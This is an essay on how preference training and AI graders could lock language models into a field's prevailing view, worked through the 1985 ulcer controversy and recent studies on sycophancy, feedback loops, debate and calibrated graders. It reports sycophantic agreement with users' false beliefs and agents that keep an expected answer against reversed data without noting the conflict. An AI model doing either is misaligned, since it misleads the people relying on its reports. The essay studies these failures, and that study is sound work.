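Tuning made the models much more resistant to a bare contradiction, correctly in this case, since the claim was false. It made almost no difference when the claim came with supporting detail. On this evidence, a tuned model in 1985 would have tended to dismiss a patient who wrote only that bacteria cause ulcers, but would have followed a pasted summary of the Lancet study. This is less reassuring than it looks because the passages were invented. The models followed fluent text without checking it, and would presumably have followed a fluent article blaming acid for ulcers just as readily.

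The wording of a claim also affects whether models accept it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 models false statements worded in 19 styles. Larger and instruction-tuned models tended to accept them less often than smaller and base models. Appeals to authority were among the more persuasive styles, and tentative wording was among the least persuasive. In 1985, an honest account of Marshall's findings had to be tentative, so it would have been at a disadvantage.

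The resistance may come partly from the examples developers use for tuning. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) suggests that the model already learned the answers to many of these examples in pretraining, so tuning teaches it to rely less on what the user supplies. If so, the resistance would not depend on anyone's beliefs about ulcers.

These experiments used settled facts, so resistance was correct. Tests with scientific data come closer to a contested field, but they cover only tuned models. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers gave AI agents biological data, then removed or reversed the evidence behind the expected answer. With the evidence removed, agents running on Claude models still earned 77 per cent of the benchmark's credit. Reversing the evidence often did not change the answer, and most runs that kept the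 original answer did not mention a conflict. A biologist might also distrust data that contradict established biology, but would be expected to say so.

Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave an agent data from simulated worlds with slightly altered physical laws. In one world, drag rose with speed to the power of 1.6. The agent's analysis suggested a power of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because that law was simpler. In another world, gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of the 2 in Newton's law, and the agent found the altered law in four of five trials. If familiarity were the main obstacle, Newton's law should have been the hardest to give up. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials and makes no causal claim.

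Hinks, whose tests of biological hypotheses found models underconfident, also measured how their estimates changed with new evidence. On average, every model raised its estimate after supporting evidence and lowered it after opposing evidence, though by very different amounts. Tuned models can evidently update in the right direction, but no one has tested whether they update less than their base versions on a disputed question.

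*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a way to test this without knowing the correct answers. If a model weighs evidence properly, its starting belief should not predict which way that belief will change, because any predictable change should already be part of it. Researchers can record the model's belief before and after it reads evidence on many questions, then fit a line that predicts the change from the starting belief. A positive slope means that views that began strong tend to get stronger whatever the evidence, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. Applying this method to a base model and its tuned versions on open disputes would test the fifth premise fairly directly.

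### When models supply the next model's data

A view becomes entrenched in the third sense if a model's answers influence the people, graders or documents that train its successor. The effect depends largely on how much of the new training text on a question comes from the old model. In an invented example, human writing splits 60/40 for the consensus view, raters prefer that view 75 per cent of the time, and every generation trains with a β of 1. The table shows the percentage of answers giving the consensus view after each generation's training.

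| Share of the next model's text on the question that comes from the previous model | First model | Second model | Third model | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Half | 81.8 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
| All | 81.8 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 100 |

If all the text comes from the previous model, three generations of gentle training have the same effect as one generation at a β of 3. If half does, the loop levels off at 90 per cent because human writing keeps pulling it back. The human writing in this example never changes, but the limit would rise if authors began to copy the model's view.

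There is some evidence that raters use language models. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of crowdworkers on a summarising task used one. That was three years ago, and the workers were writing text, which is easier to hand over to a chatbot than choosing between two answers. The study shows that paid workers will use models to save time, but not how many raters do so or whether it changes their choices. A rater who asked a chatbot which account of ulcers was right would mostly be passing on the chatbot's view as a human preference.

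AI graders could create a shorter feedback loop, since a grader trained on an earlier model's answers may reward the same view in the next model. A search found no study that measured this, so it is an inference from how graders are trained.

The most developed account of the whole loop is by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They modelled a group of users and one AI, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps taking noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which learns its view from the users. The users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The result depends on the number of users and on two weights, λ₁ for how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ for how much each user trusts the AI:

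number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below this threshold, the group's estimate converges on the truth. Above it, the estimate almost certainly settles on a false value, even though measurements continue. Each new measurement adds a fixed amount of information, while the recycled opinions multiply in every round and eventually outweigh it. With 100 users, both weights need only exceed 0.1 for this to happen. But the researchers note that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, so a large group doesn't guarantee lock-in.

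In one simulation, 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, stood in for people with views on disputed topics taken from Reddit. They repeatedly consulted another copy that could see all of those views, and on all four topics the group ended up close to one extreme. Because the simulation used language models instead of people and introduced no new evidence, it shows that such a feedback loop can occur but not how fast it would develop among physicians.

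Qiu and colleagues also analysed about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models over a year, looking for changes in the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. It turned downwards around the dates when new model versions were released. In a stricter analysis of individual heavy users, the effects on all six measures were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and say they do not yet know why the drops occurred. Less varied messages also do not show that users hold false beliefs, and the measure excluded most science. The strongest part of the paper is the mathematics, which shows that honest users who keep measuring can still lock in an error, but the evidence that this is happening is weak.

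### Retraining, retrieval and prompts

Developers train new models often, models can look up recent papers, and users can ask for minority views. People usually cite these to argue that the problem won't last. Each of them helps, but for ulcers they would have helped at different times.

Retraining adds newer text but does not remove the old. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) built 16,501 questions from systematic reviews of medical research, including 512 on which the medical consensus had changed. All eight models tested relied on outdated knowledge. Most of the text about ulcers used to pretrain a model in 1995 would likewise have focused on acid, though raters who accepted the NIH panel's advice could have corrected the model. That correction could have failed if the developer had reused ratings from 1990 or used an AI grader whose training text ended then.

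Retrieval works well, though not perfectly, once an authoritative correction exists. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old clinical recommendation and evidence from the guideline that had revised it, then asked for an up-to-date recommendation. Across 1,709 revisions, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0 per cent of cases and gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6 per cent, but included every relevant part of the revision in only 77.9 per cent. The small model Qwen3-4B included every relevant part in 58.5 per cent. Where one recommendation had replaced another outright, as antibiotics largely replaced long-term acid suppression for ulcers, Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5 per cent of the changes but fully incorporated only 41.1 per cent.

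Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9 per cent of its answers, so most of these failures do not appear to come from holding on to the old view. Common errors included leaving out a condition or misstating the strength of a recommendation. Telling the model to give priority to the revised evidence cut the outdated content to 4.3 per cent but barely changed how often it fully incorporated the revision. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, chosen to include many failures, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically incorrect. Zeng and colleagues did not test base models, so their results do not show whether post-training caused the failures.

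These models received a guideline that already stated the new answer. In 1985 a search would have returned the Lancet study among many articles on acid, with no official guidance on which was right. A model that weighed sources by number or authority would have favored the acid explanation even with the Lancet study in its prompt.

Prompts could have recovered the minority view earliest. Marshall could have told a model what to look for. A patient who had never heard of the bacterium could not have asked about it, but she could have asked what critics of the standard account said and how good their evidence was. The free-text results of Dierking and colleagues suggest that even a heavily tuned model would usually attempt an answer. The model's default answer matters because few patients would think to ask.

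For a single model, the reply is mostly right once the field's view has changed. It helps much less during the decade between the Lancet study and the NIH panel, when physicians still had to run the trials that would settle the question. Relying on models could also lengthen such a period. Qiu and colleagues raise the possibility that authors and reviewers who both use language models will steer science towards the models' views. If the judges who rejected Marshall's report in 1983 and the Lancet's reviewers had consulted the same model about whether bacteria could cause ulcers, they would have been more likely to reach the same verdict.

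## Ways of grading that depend less on the grader's beliefs

Retraining, retrieval and prompting all act after a model has learned its graders' view. Developers could instead change the grading so that the graders' shared beliefs have less influence on what the model learns. In a contested field, such a method has to work without anyone knowing which side is right.

The claim that a bacterium causes most duodenal ulcers is a good test. Suppose again that the base model of 1985 gives acid as the cause in 60 per cent of its answers and bacteria in the other 40 per cent, and that raters choose the acid answer three times out of four. At a β of 3, ordinary preference fine-tuning would raise the share of acid answers to 97.6 per cent.

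### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues, whose theorems describe how training magnifies agreement with the user, also derived the smallest change to the reward that prevents it. Whenever a user has shown a false belief, they subtract a penalty from the replies that agree with it:

corrected reward = r(y) − λ × A(y)

Here A(y) is 1 if reply y agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. The penalty has the size

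λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over the base model's agreeing and correcting replies. Suppose a patient blames stress for her ulcer and raters choose the agreeing reply three times out of four. At a β of 3, m₁/m₀ is 27 and λ is 1.1, which equals the reward gap and cancels it. The trained model then agrees with her exactly as often as the base model did. Many other models would also meet that condition. The proof shows that this one stays closest, in KL distance, to the model that ordinary training would have produced, so it gives up as little as possible of what the ratings taught.

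A separate penalty for each question would take a lot of work and might not carry over to new questions, so Shapira and colleagues also derived a single penalty for all false beliefs, which keeps average agreement at the base model's level. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but they have not tested their own penalty. It would need a detector that recognises agreement, which is difficult because users often imply a belief without stating it. A model trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

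In a contested field, the harder problem is deciding which beliefs are false. A developer in 1985 would have asked gastroenterologists, and most would have called the bacterial theory false. The penalty would then apply to replies that agree with a patient who suspects bacteria. But it only stops agreement from rising, and raters who prefer the acid answer already push this agreement down. So m₁ is smaller than m₀, λ is zero, and training cuts the bacterial answer from 40 to 2.4 per cent, as it would without the penalty. The penalty doesn't apply when a patient blames acid, because the developer considers that belief true, or when a patient asks neutrally, because they have shown no belief. If raters prefer acid whoever is asking, all three patients get the acid answer 97.6 per cent of the time.

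### Holding the base model's split

The same mathematics suggests a variant that needs no list of false beliefs. This is an inference from the theorem, and Shapira and colleagues did not propose it. Let A(y) be 1 if the reply blames acid, whatever the user believes, and require the trained model to blame acid exactly as often as the base model did. The formula for λ stays the same, except that λ may now be negative:

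λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

In the ulcer example, this subtracts 1.1 from the score of every acid reply and leaves the model at 60/40. If raters had leaned towards bacteria, λ would have been negative and the rule would have added to the score of acid replies. Raters' judgements of quality still count, so training favours the clearer and more careful replies among those that blame acid and among those that blame bacteria. Huang and colleagues' ceiling on reward gaps limits how far a lean can grow, whereas this rule cancels the lean on the questions it covers.

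The rule is only as good as the split it preserves, which in 1985 might well have been 95/5. Researchers would also have trouble measuring that split, since the untuned models in Liu and colleagues' experiment chose the first option on a list almost every time. If the rule froze the share of every kind of answer, a model that hedged 35 per cent of the time before tuning would still do so afterwards, even though hedging was the best answer available. A developer could avoid this by fixing only the ratio of firm acid answers to firm bacterial ones and letting the share of hedged answers grow.

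Someone must also choose which questions to freeze. That is easier than choosing the right side, but a gastroenterologist who thought the acid theory was settled would not have put the cause of ulcers on the list.

### Graders that predict the split among raters

An AI grader that names a winner discards the information that some raters would have chosen the other reply. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained graders to state the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer the second of two replies. If several raters have judged the same pair, the grader can learn directly from the share of votes. If each pair has only one vote, the grader can learn by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score:

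reward = 1 − (p − v)²

Here p is the probability that the grader states for a reply, and v is 1 if the rater chose that reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose three quarters of raters choose the acid reply. A grader that always states 0.75 averages 0.81, while a grader that always states 1 and one that always states 0.5 both average 0.75. The grader scores highest by stating the true share, even though it learns only from single votes.

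With 50,000 votes in total, training on one vote for each of 50,000 pairs generally produced better graders than training on ten votes for each of 5,000 pairs, probably because the larger set covered more varied questions. The table compares the graders trained on single votes with two methods that skip this training. One asks the untrained grader to reason and then state a probability. The other rescales the untrained grader's internal probabilities by a constant fitted to separate examples.

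| Grader | Mean squared error in predicted share | Calibration error | Agreement with the majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, asked | 0.107 | 0.087 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, rescaled | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, asked | 0.157 | 0.169 | 72.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, rescaled | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | 0.089 | 0.102 | 85.8 |

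Training clearly helped Qwen. For Gemma, rescaling predicted the shares almost as well as training did, and was slightly better calibrated. An error of 0.076 means the stated share was typically off by about 28 percentage points. Some of that error comes from the targets, which are based on only ten votes each, but a grader this imprecise could easily confuse a 60/40 dispute with an 80/20 one.

Li and colleagues simulated the raters by giving a single model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, a randomly chosen persona for each vote. They also tested their graders on 1,000 examples that three people had judged. The trained Gemma grader agreed with the human majority 73 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-4. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the grader predicts the size of the minority.

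The method works as well on contested questions as on settled ones, because its target is opinion. In the ulcer example, a perfect grader would give the acid reply 0.75. The effect on the language model depends on how the developer uses that number, which Li and colleagues did not test. If the developer used the shares 0.75 and 0.25 directly as rewards, the acid answer would rise to 87 per cent of the model's replies at a β of 3 and 99.6 per cent at a β of 10. To preserve the disagreement, the developer would have to train the model to match the shares, or use them to find disputed questions and reward hedged answers to them.

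Matching the raters' split would give 75/25, but that split depends on which raters the developer sampled. A panel of only gastroenterologists might have split 95/5, and adding microbiologists might have changed that even if the evidence about ulcers stayed the same.

### Probabilities scored against experiments

The Brier reward can also use the result of an experiment instead of a rater's vote. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found that recent models were underconfident about biological hypotheses, and they trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to judge them better. In each exercise, the model read a hypothesis and the results of 2 to 16 related experiments, then stated the probability that the hypothesis was supported. The reward depended on a further measurement that the researchers had held back. The training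 set contained 96,000 exercises, divided equally among three areas of biology.

A forecaster that always says 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25 on these questions, where lower is better. The trained versions scored better than that in every area, and the best averaged 0.177. Training also improved how the model responded to new results, which matters as much as the overall score for a model that might have to revise a mistaken view. When it answered without reasoning, the untrained model changed its estimates about eight times as much as the results justified, measured in log-odds, though random variation in its answers exaggerates that figure. After training, its changes were close to the right size.

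Whether such training would copy a field's mistakes depends on where the correct answers come from, and the three areas differ.

| Area | Example of a hypothesis | What counts as support | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug response | A drug lowers the activity of a gene in certain cancer cells | A statistically significant change of sufficient size in the stated direction | Laboratory measurements of treated cells |
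| Gene dependency | Certain cancer cells need a gene in order to grow | Disabling the gene slows growth past a threshold | Laboratory screens |
| Genetic association | A genetic variant raises the level of a trait | An association in the stated direction that passes a very strict significance test | A catalogue of published associations |

In the first two areas, no expert decided whether a hypothesis was true, so a belief that biologists share could not directly affect the answer. Systematic measurement errors could, and so could the thresholds, which people chose. The third area depends more on the literature because its catalogue collects significant published findings. The catalogue therefore contains few negative results, and a false association that was published could count as a correct answer.

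In all three areas, "not supported" includes inconclusive results, which make up about two thirds of the negative answers on drug response and 85 per cent in the other two areas. The model therefore learns to predict whether one test will pass a threshold, which is not quite the same as predicting whether the hypothesis is true. For example, a small antibiotic trial in 1985 could have missed the threshold and counted against the bacterial theory.

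In the genetic area, 53 per cent of the test answers appeared in the evidence used for training. Removing those questions changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so this overlap does not explain the improvement.

Open questions have no results to score against, but a developer could train a model on questions that do and hope that its habits carry over. Igoe and colleagues tested this by training a model on two of three areas and testing it on the third. The model kept 70 per cent of its advantage on drug response but only 26 per cent on genetic associations. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones did not. The researchers acknowledge that even the calibration may have carried over only because exactly half of the hypotheses in every area were supported. At best, a model trained this way in 1985 might have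 learned not to be 98 per cent sure of the acid theory of ulcers, without learning anything that favoured the bacterial theory.

Before a developer could score the ulcer claim itself, somebody would have to turn it into a prediction, for example that ulcers return less often after antibiotics than after cimetidine alone. No answer would receive a score until a trial reported its results. If the trial favoured antibiotics, a model that had given the prediction a probability of 0.4 would score 0.64, and one that had given it 0.02 would score 0.04.

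### Debate before the verdict

Some raters might judge contested answers better if they heard both sides first. In AI debate, a method proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Its proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so that even a judge with little knowledge will tend to choose the truth.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on people who had already taken sides. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking viral particles. For each claim, participants then questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides for three rounds, and judged the claim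 again. In a comparison condition, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Rater's general view | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The study's headline gains, 15.2 points for mainstream raters and 4.7 for sceptics, compare results after debate with results after a single adviser, and the figure for sceptics could be due to chance. Much of the 15.2-point difference arose because the single adviser talked mainstream raters out of a correct answer in 22.9 per cent of sessions, compared with 8.6 per cent for debate. This matters for preference ratings because a rater who reads one persuasive reply is in much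 the same position as a rater with a single adviser.

The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so their general outlook was evidently a poor guide to what they believed about a particular claim. Raters who began with a wrong answer and high confidence are closer to the gastroenterologists of 1985. A third of them changed to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42 per cent after a session with a single adviser, though this difference could also be due to chance. Debate seems to have protected correct beliefs better than it corrected firm mistakes. Experts had decided which claims were true by checking them against journal articles, so a gain in accuracy was a move towards the published literature. In 1985 that would have meant a move towards the theory that acid caused ulcers.

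*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that measured belief about the question more directly. It used ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. In each condition, about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy on specific questions from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged, moving it from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so part of the debate group's gain may be regression to the mean after an unusually low starting score.

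AI judges benefited less from debate, which is a problem because developers need far more verdicts than people can supply. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no instructions about what to believe, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, which could be due to chance, and raised GPT-5.2's from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. They then instructed the judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate strengthened both beliefs in Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, so the effect depends on the judge. Rahman and colleagues had more success with GPT-4o. When it judged in the persona of one of their participants, its accuracy after debate was 78.5 per cent, higher than that of the participants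 themselves.

Using several judges helped people more than it helped models. Weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 after. In panels of copies of one AI model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up during discussion more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. A developer who wants a panel to protect minority views should probably collect the votes before the judges talk.

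In a 1985 debate about the cause of ulcers, the side arguing for acid would have cited decades of textbooks and the success of cimetidine, and the other side would have cited the relapses after treatment and the Perth study. A gastroenterologist judging the debate might have gone from 95 per cent sure that acid was the cause to 80 per cent. The acid side would still have won, so the developer would need to record the judge's confidence as well as the winner to capture the change. However well the two sides argued, neither could have cited the trials that eventually settled the question.

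### Labels from the model's own consistency

Another approach takes its labels from the pretrained model instead of from raters. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has the model label a large set of items, for instance by marking statements as true or false. A program looks for contradictions, such as two incompatible answers both marked true, and resolves them in favour of the most probable consistent labels. It then splits the items into groups, trains the model on the labels of all the groups but one, and has the model relabel the group it left out. After several rounds, the remaining labels are those that the other labels predict well, and the program trains the final model on them.

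*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that methods of this kind, including debate, have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. It argues that they all search for the most coherent set of answers, the set to which the pretrained model gives the highest joint probability. Many sets may fit the few cases with known answers, and preferring the most coherent one guards against fitting those cases by accident. The argument relies on a pretrained model being the best available approximation to the process that generated the data. For ulcers in 1985, much of that process was physicians writing about acid.

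A coherent falsehood could therefore win. Take four statements:

- Acid causes most ulcers.
- Bacteria cannot live long in the stomach.
- Lasting treatment requires suppressing acid.
- Antibiotics do not stop ulcers from returning.

Someone who held the acid theory would call all four true, and someone who held the bacterial theory would call all four false. Suppose the base model gives the first statement a 60 per cent probability of being true and, once the first label is fixed, gives each matching label for the other three a probability of 90 per cent. The acid set then has a joint probability of 0.6 × 0.9³, or about 0.44, and the bacterial set has 0.4 × 0.9³, or about 0.29. A search for the most coherent labels would choose the acid set every time, turning the base model's 60/40 lean into a fixed answer with no rater involved.

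Adding evidence to the set could reverse the result. Suppose it also includes two findings that the model treats as true, that ulcers often return after cimetidine and that all of Marshall's patients with duodenal ulcers carried the bacterium. If each finding has a probability of 0.8 on the bacterial theory and 0.4 on the acid theory, the joint probabilities become 0.07 for acid and 0.19 for bacteria, which makes the minority view the more probable one. Scientists often argue this way, by asking which theory explains more of the known facts. But the model must have learned that these findings favour bacteria, and very little of its training text would have made that connection.

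### Scoring raters against one another

Peer prediction keeps the raters but needs no answer key. Economists designed it for reports that nobody can check, such as opinions about the quality of a product. In a simple version, two raters judge the same claims separately, and each receives this score:

score = share of matches on the same claim − share of matches on different claims

The second term measures how often the two raters would match by chance, by comparing one rater's judgement of one claim with the other's judgement of a different claim. If both raters call everything true, each term is 1 and the score is 0. If both read the evidence carefully, their judgements will match more often on the same claim than on different ones, so careful work earns a higher score as long as the other rater is careful too.

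The scheme rewards raters for agreeing, whether they agree because they found the truth or because they read the same textbook. Suppose the textbook calls half of 100 medical claims true. Two raters who copy it match on every claim and score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the highest possible score. A third rater studies the evidence and disagrees with the textbook on ten claims, five in each direction. Paired with one of the copiers, she scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, even if she is right on all ten. The copiers score higher because their answers are coherent, as the acid theory's four statements are.

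A related method also asks each rater to predict how the others will answer, and chooses the answer that is more common than predicted. Suppose 25 per cent of raters in 1985 had chosen bacteria as the cause of ulcers, when raters on average expected only 10 per cent to do so. The method would choose bacteria, although the other 75 per cent had chosen acid. It works when people with better information know that most others lack it. But it would also choose a fringe theory that had more followers than raters predicted. And if nearly all physicians blamed acid and knew that their colleagues did too, the method would return the majority view.

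### The ulcer claim in 1985 and 1995

The table adds a second date to the ulcer example. By 1995 the trial results are out and three quarters of raters choose the bacterial answer, but the developer is still using the old base model, which favours acid 60/40. The entries for preference shares assume that the developer trains the model to match those shares. The other numbers assume a β of 3, and the entries without numbers are judgements about the likely result.

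| Method | Answer favoured in 1985 | Answer favoured in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference fine-tuning | Acid, 97.6% | Bacteria, 94.7% |
| Penalty for agreeing with false beliefs | Acid, 97.6% | Bacteria, 94.7% |
| Holding the base model's split | Acid, 60% | Acid, 60% |
| Matching preference shares | Acid, 75% | Bacteria, 75% |
| Scoring probabilities against trials | None until a trial reports | High probability that antibiotics prevent relapse |
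| Debate | Probably acid, with less confidence | Bacteria, because one side can cite the trials |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Acid, unless the model links the findings to bacteria | The same as in 1985 |
| Peer prediction | Acid | Bacteria |

Holding the split and unsupervised elicitation depend least on raters, but they also take the longest to move away from the acid theory because their answers come from old text. Once the evidence was in, developers would have to stop holding the split or pretrain a new model. Ordinary preference fine-tuning has the largest error in 1985, but collecting new ratings in 1995 would correct much of it.

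Scoring against trial results is the only method in the table that could have rewarded a model for being ahead of its field, because it doesn't require experts to change their minds first. Its advantage would have lasted from the first convincing trial until most raters accepted the findings. Before any trial results were available, a developer could have held the split, or used an expert rubric that gave points for describing the evidence accurately.

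Each of those stopgaps works only if somebody notices that the question is open. A grader trained on preference shares could show this if raters split 75/25. But if 98 out of 100 gastroenterologists had chosen the acid answer, the grader would have reported 0.98, and the developer would have had no reason to treat a question about ulcers differently from one about the dose of a common drug.
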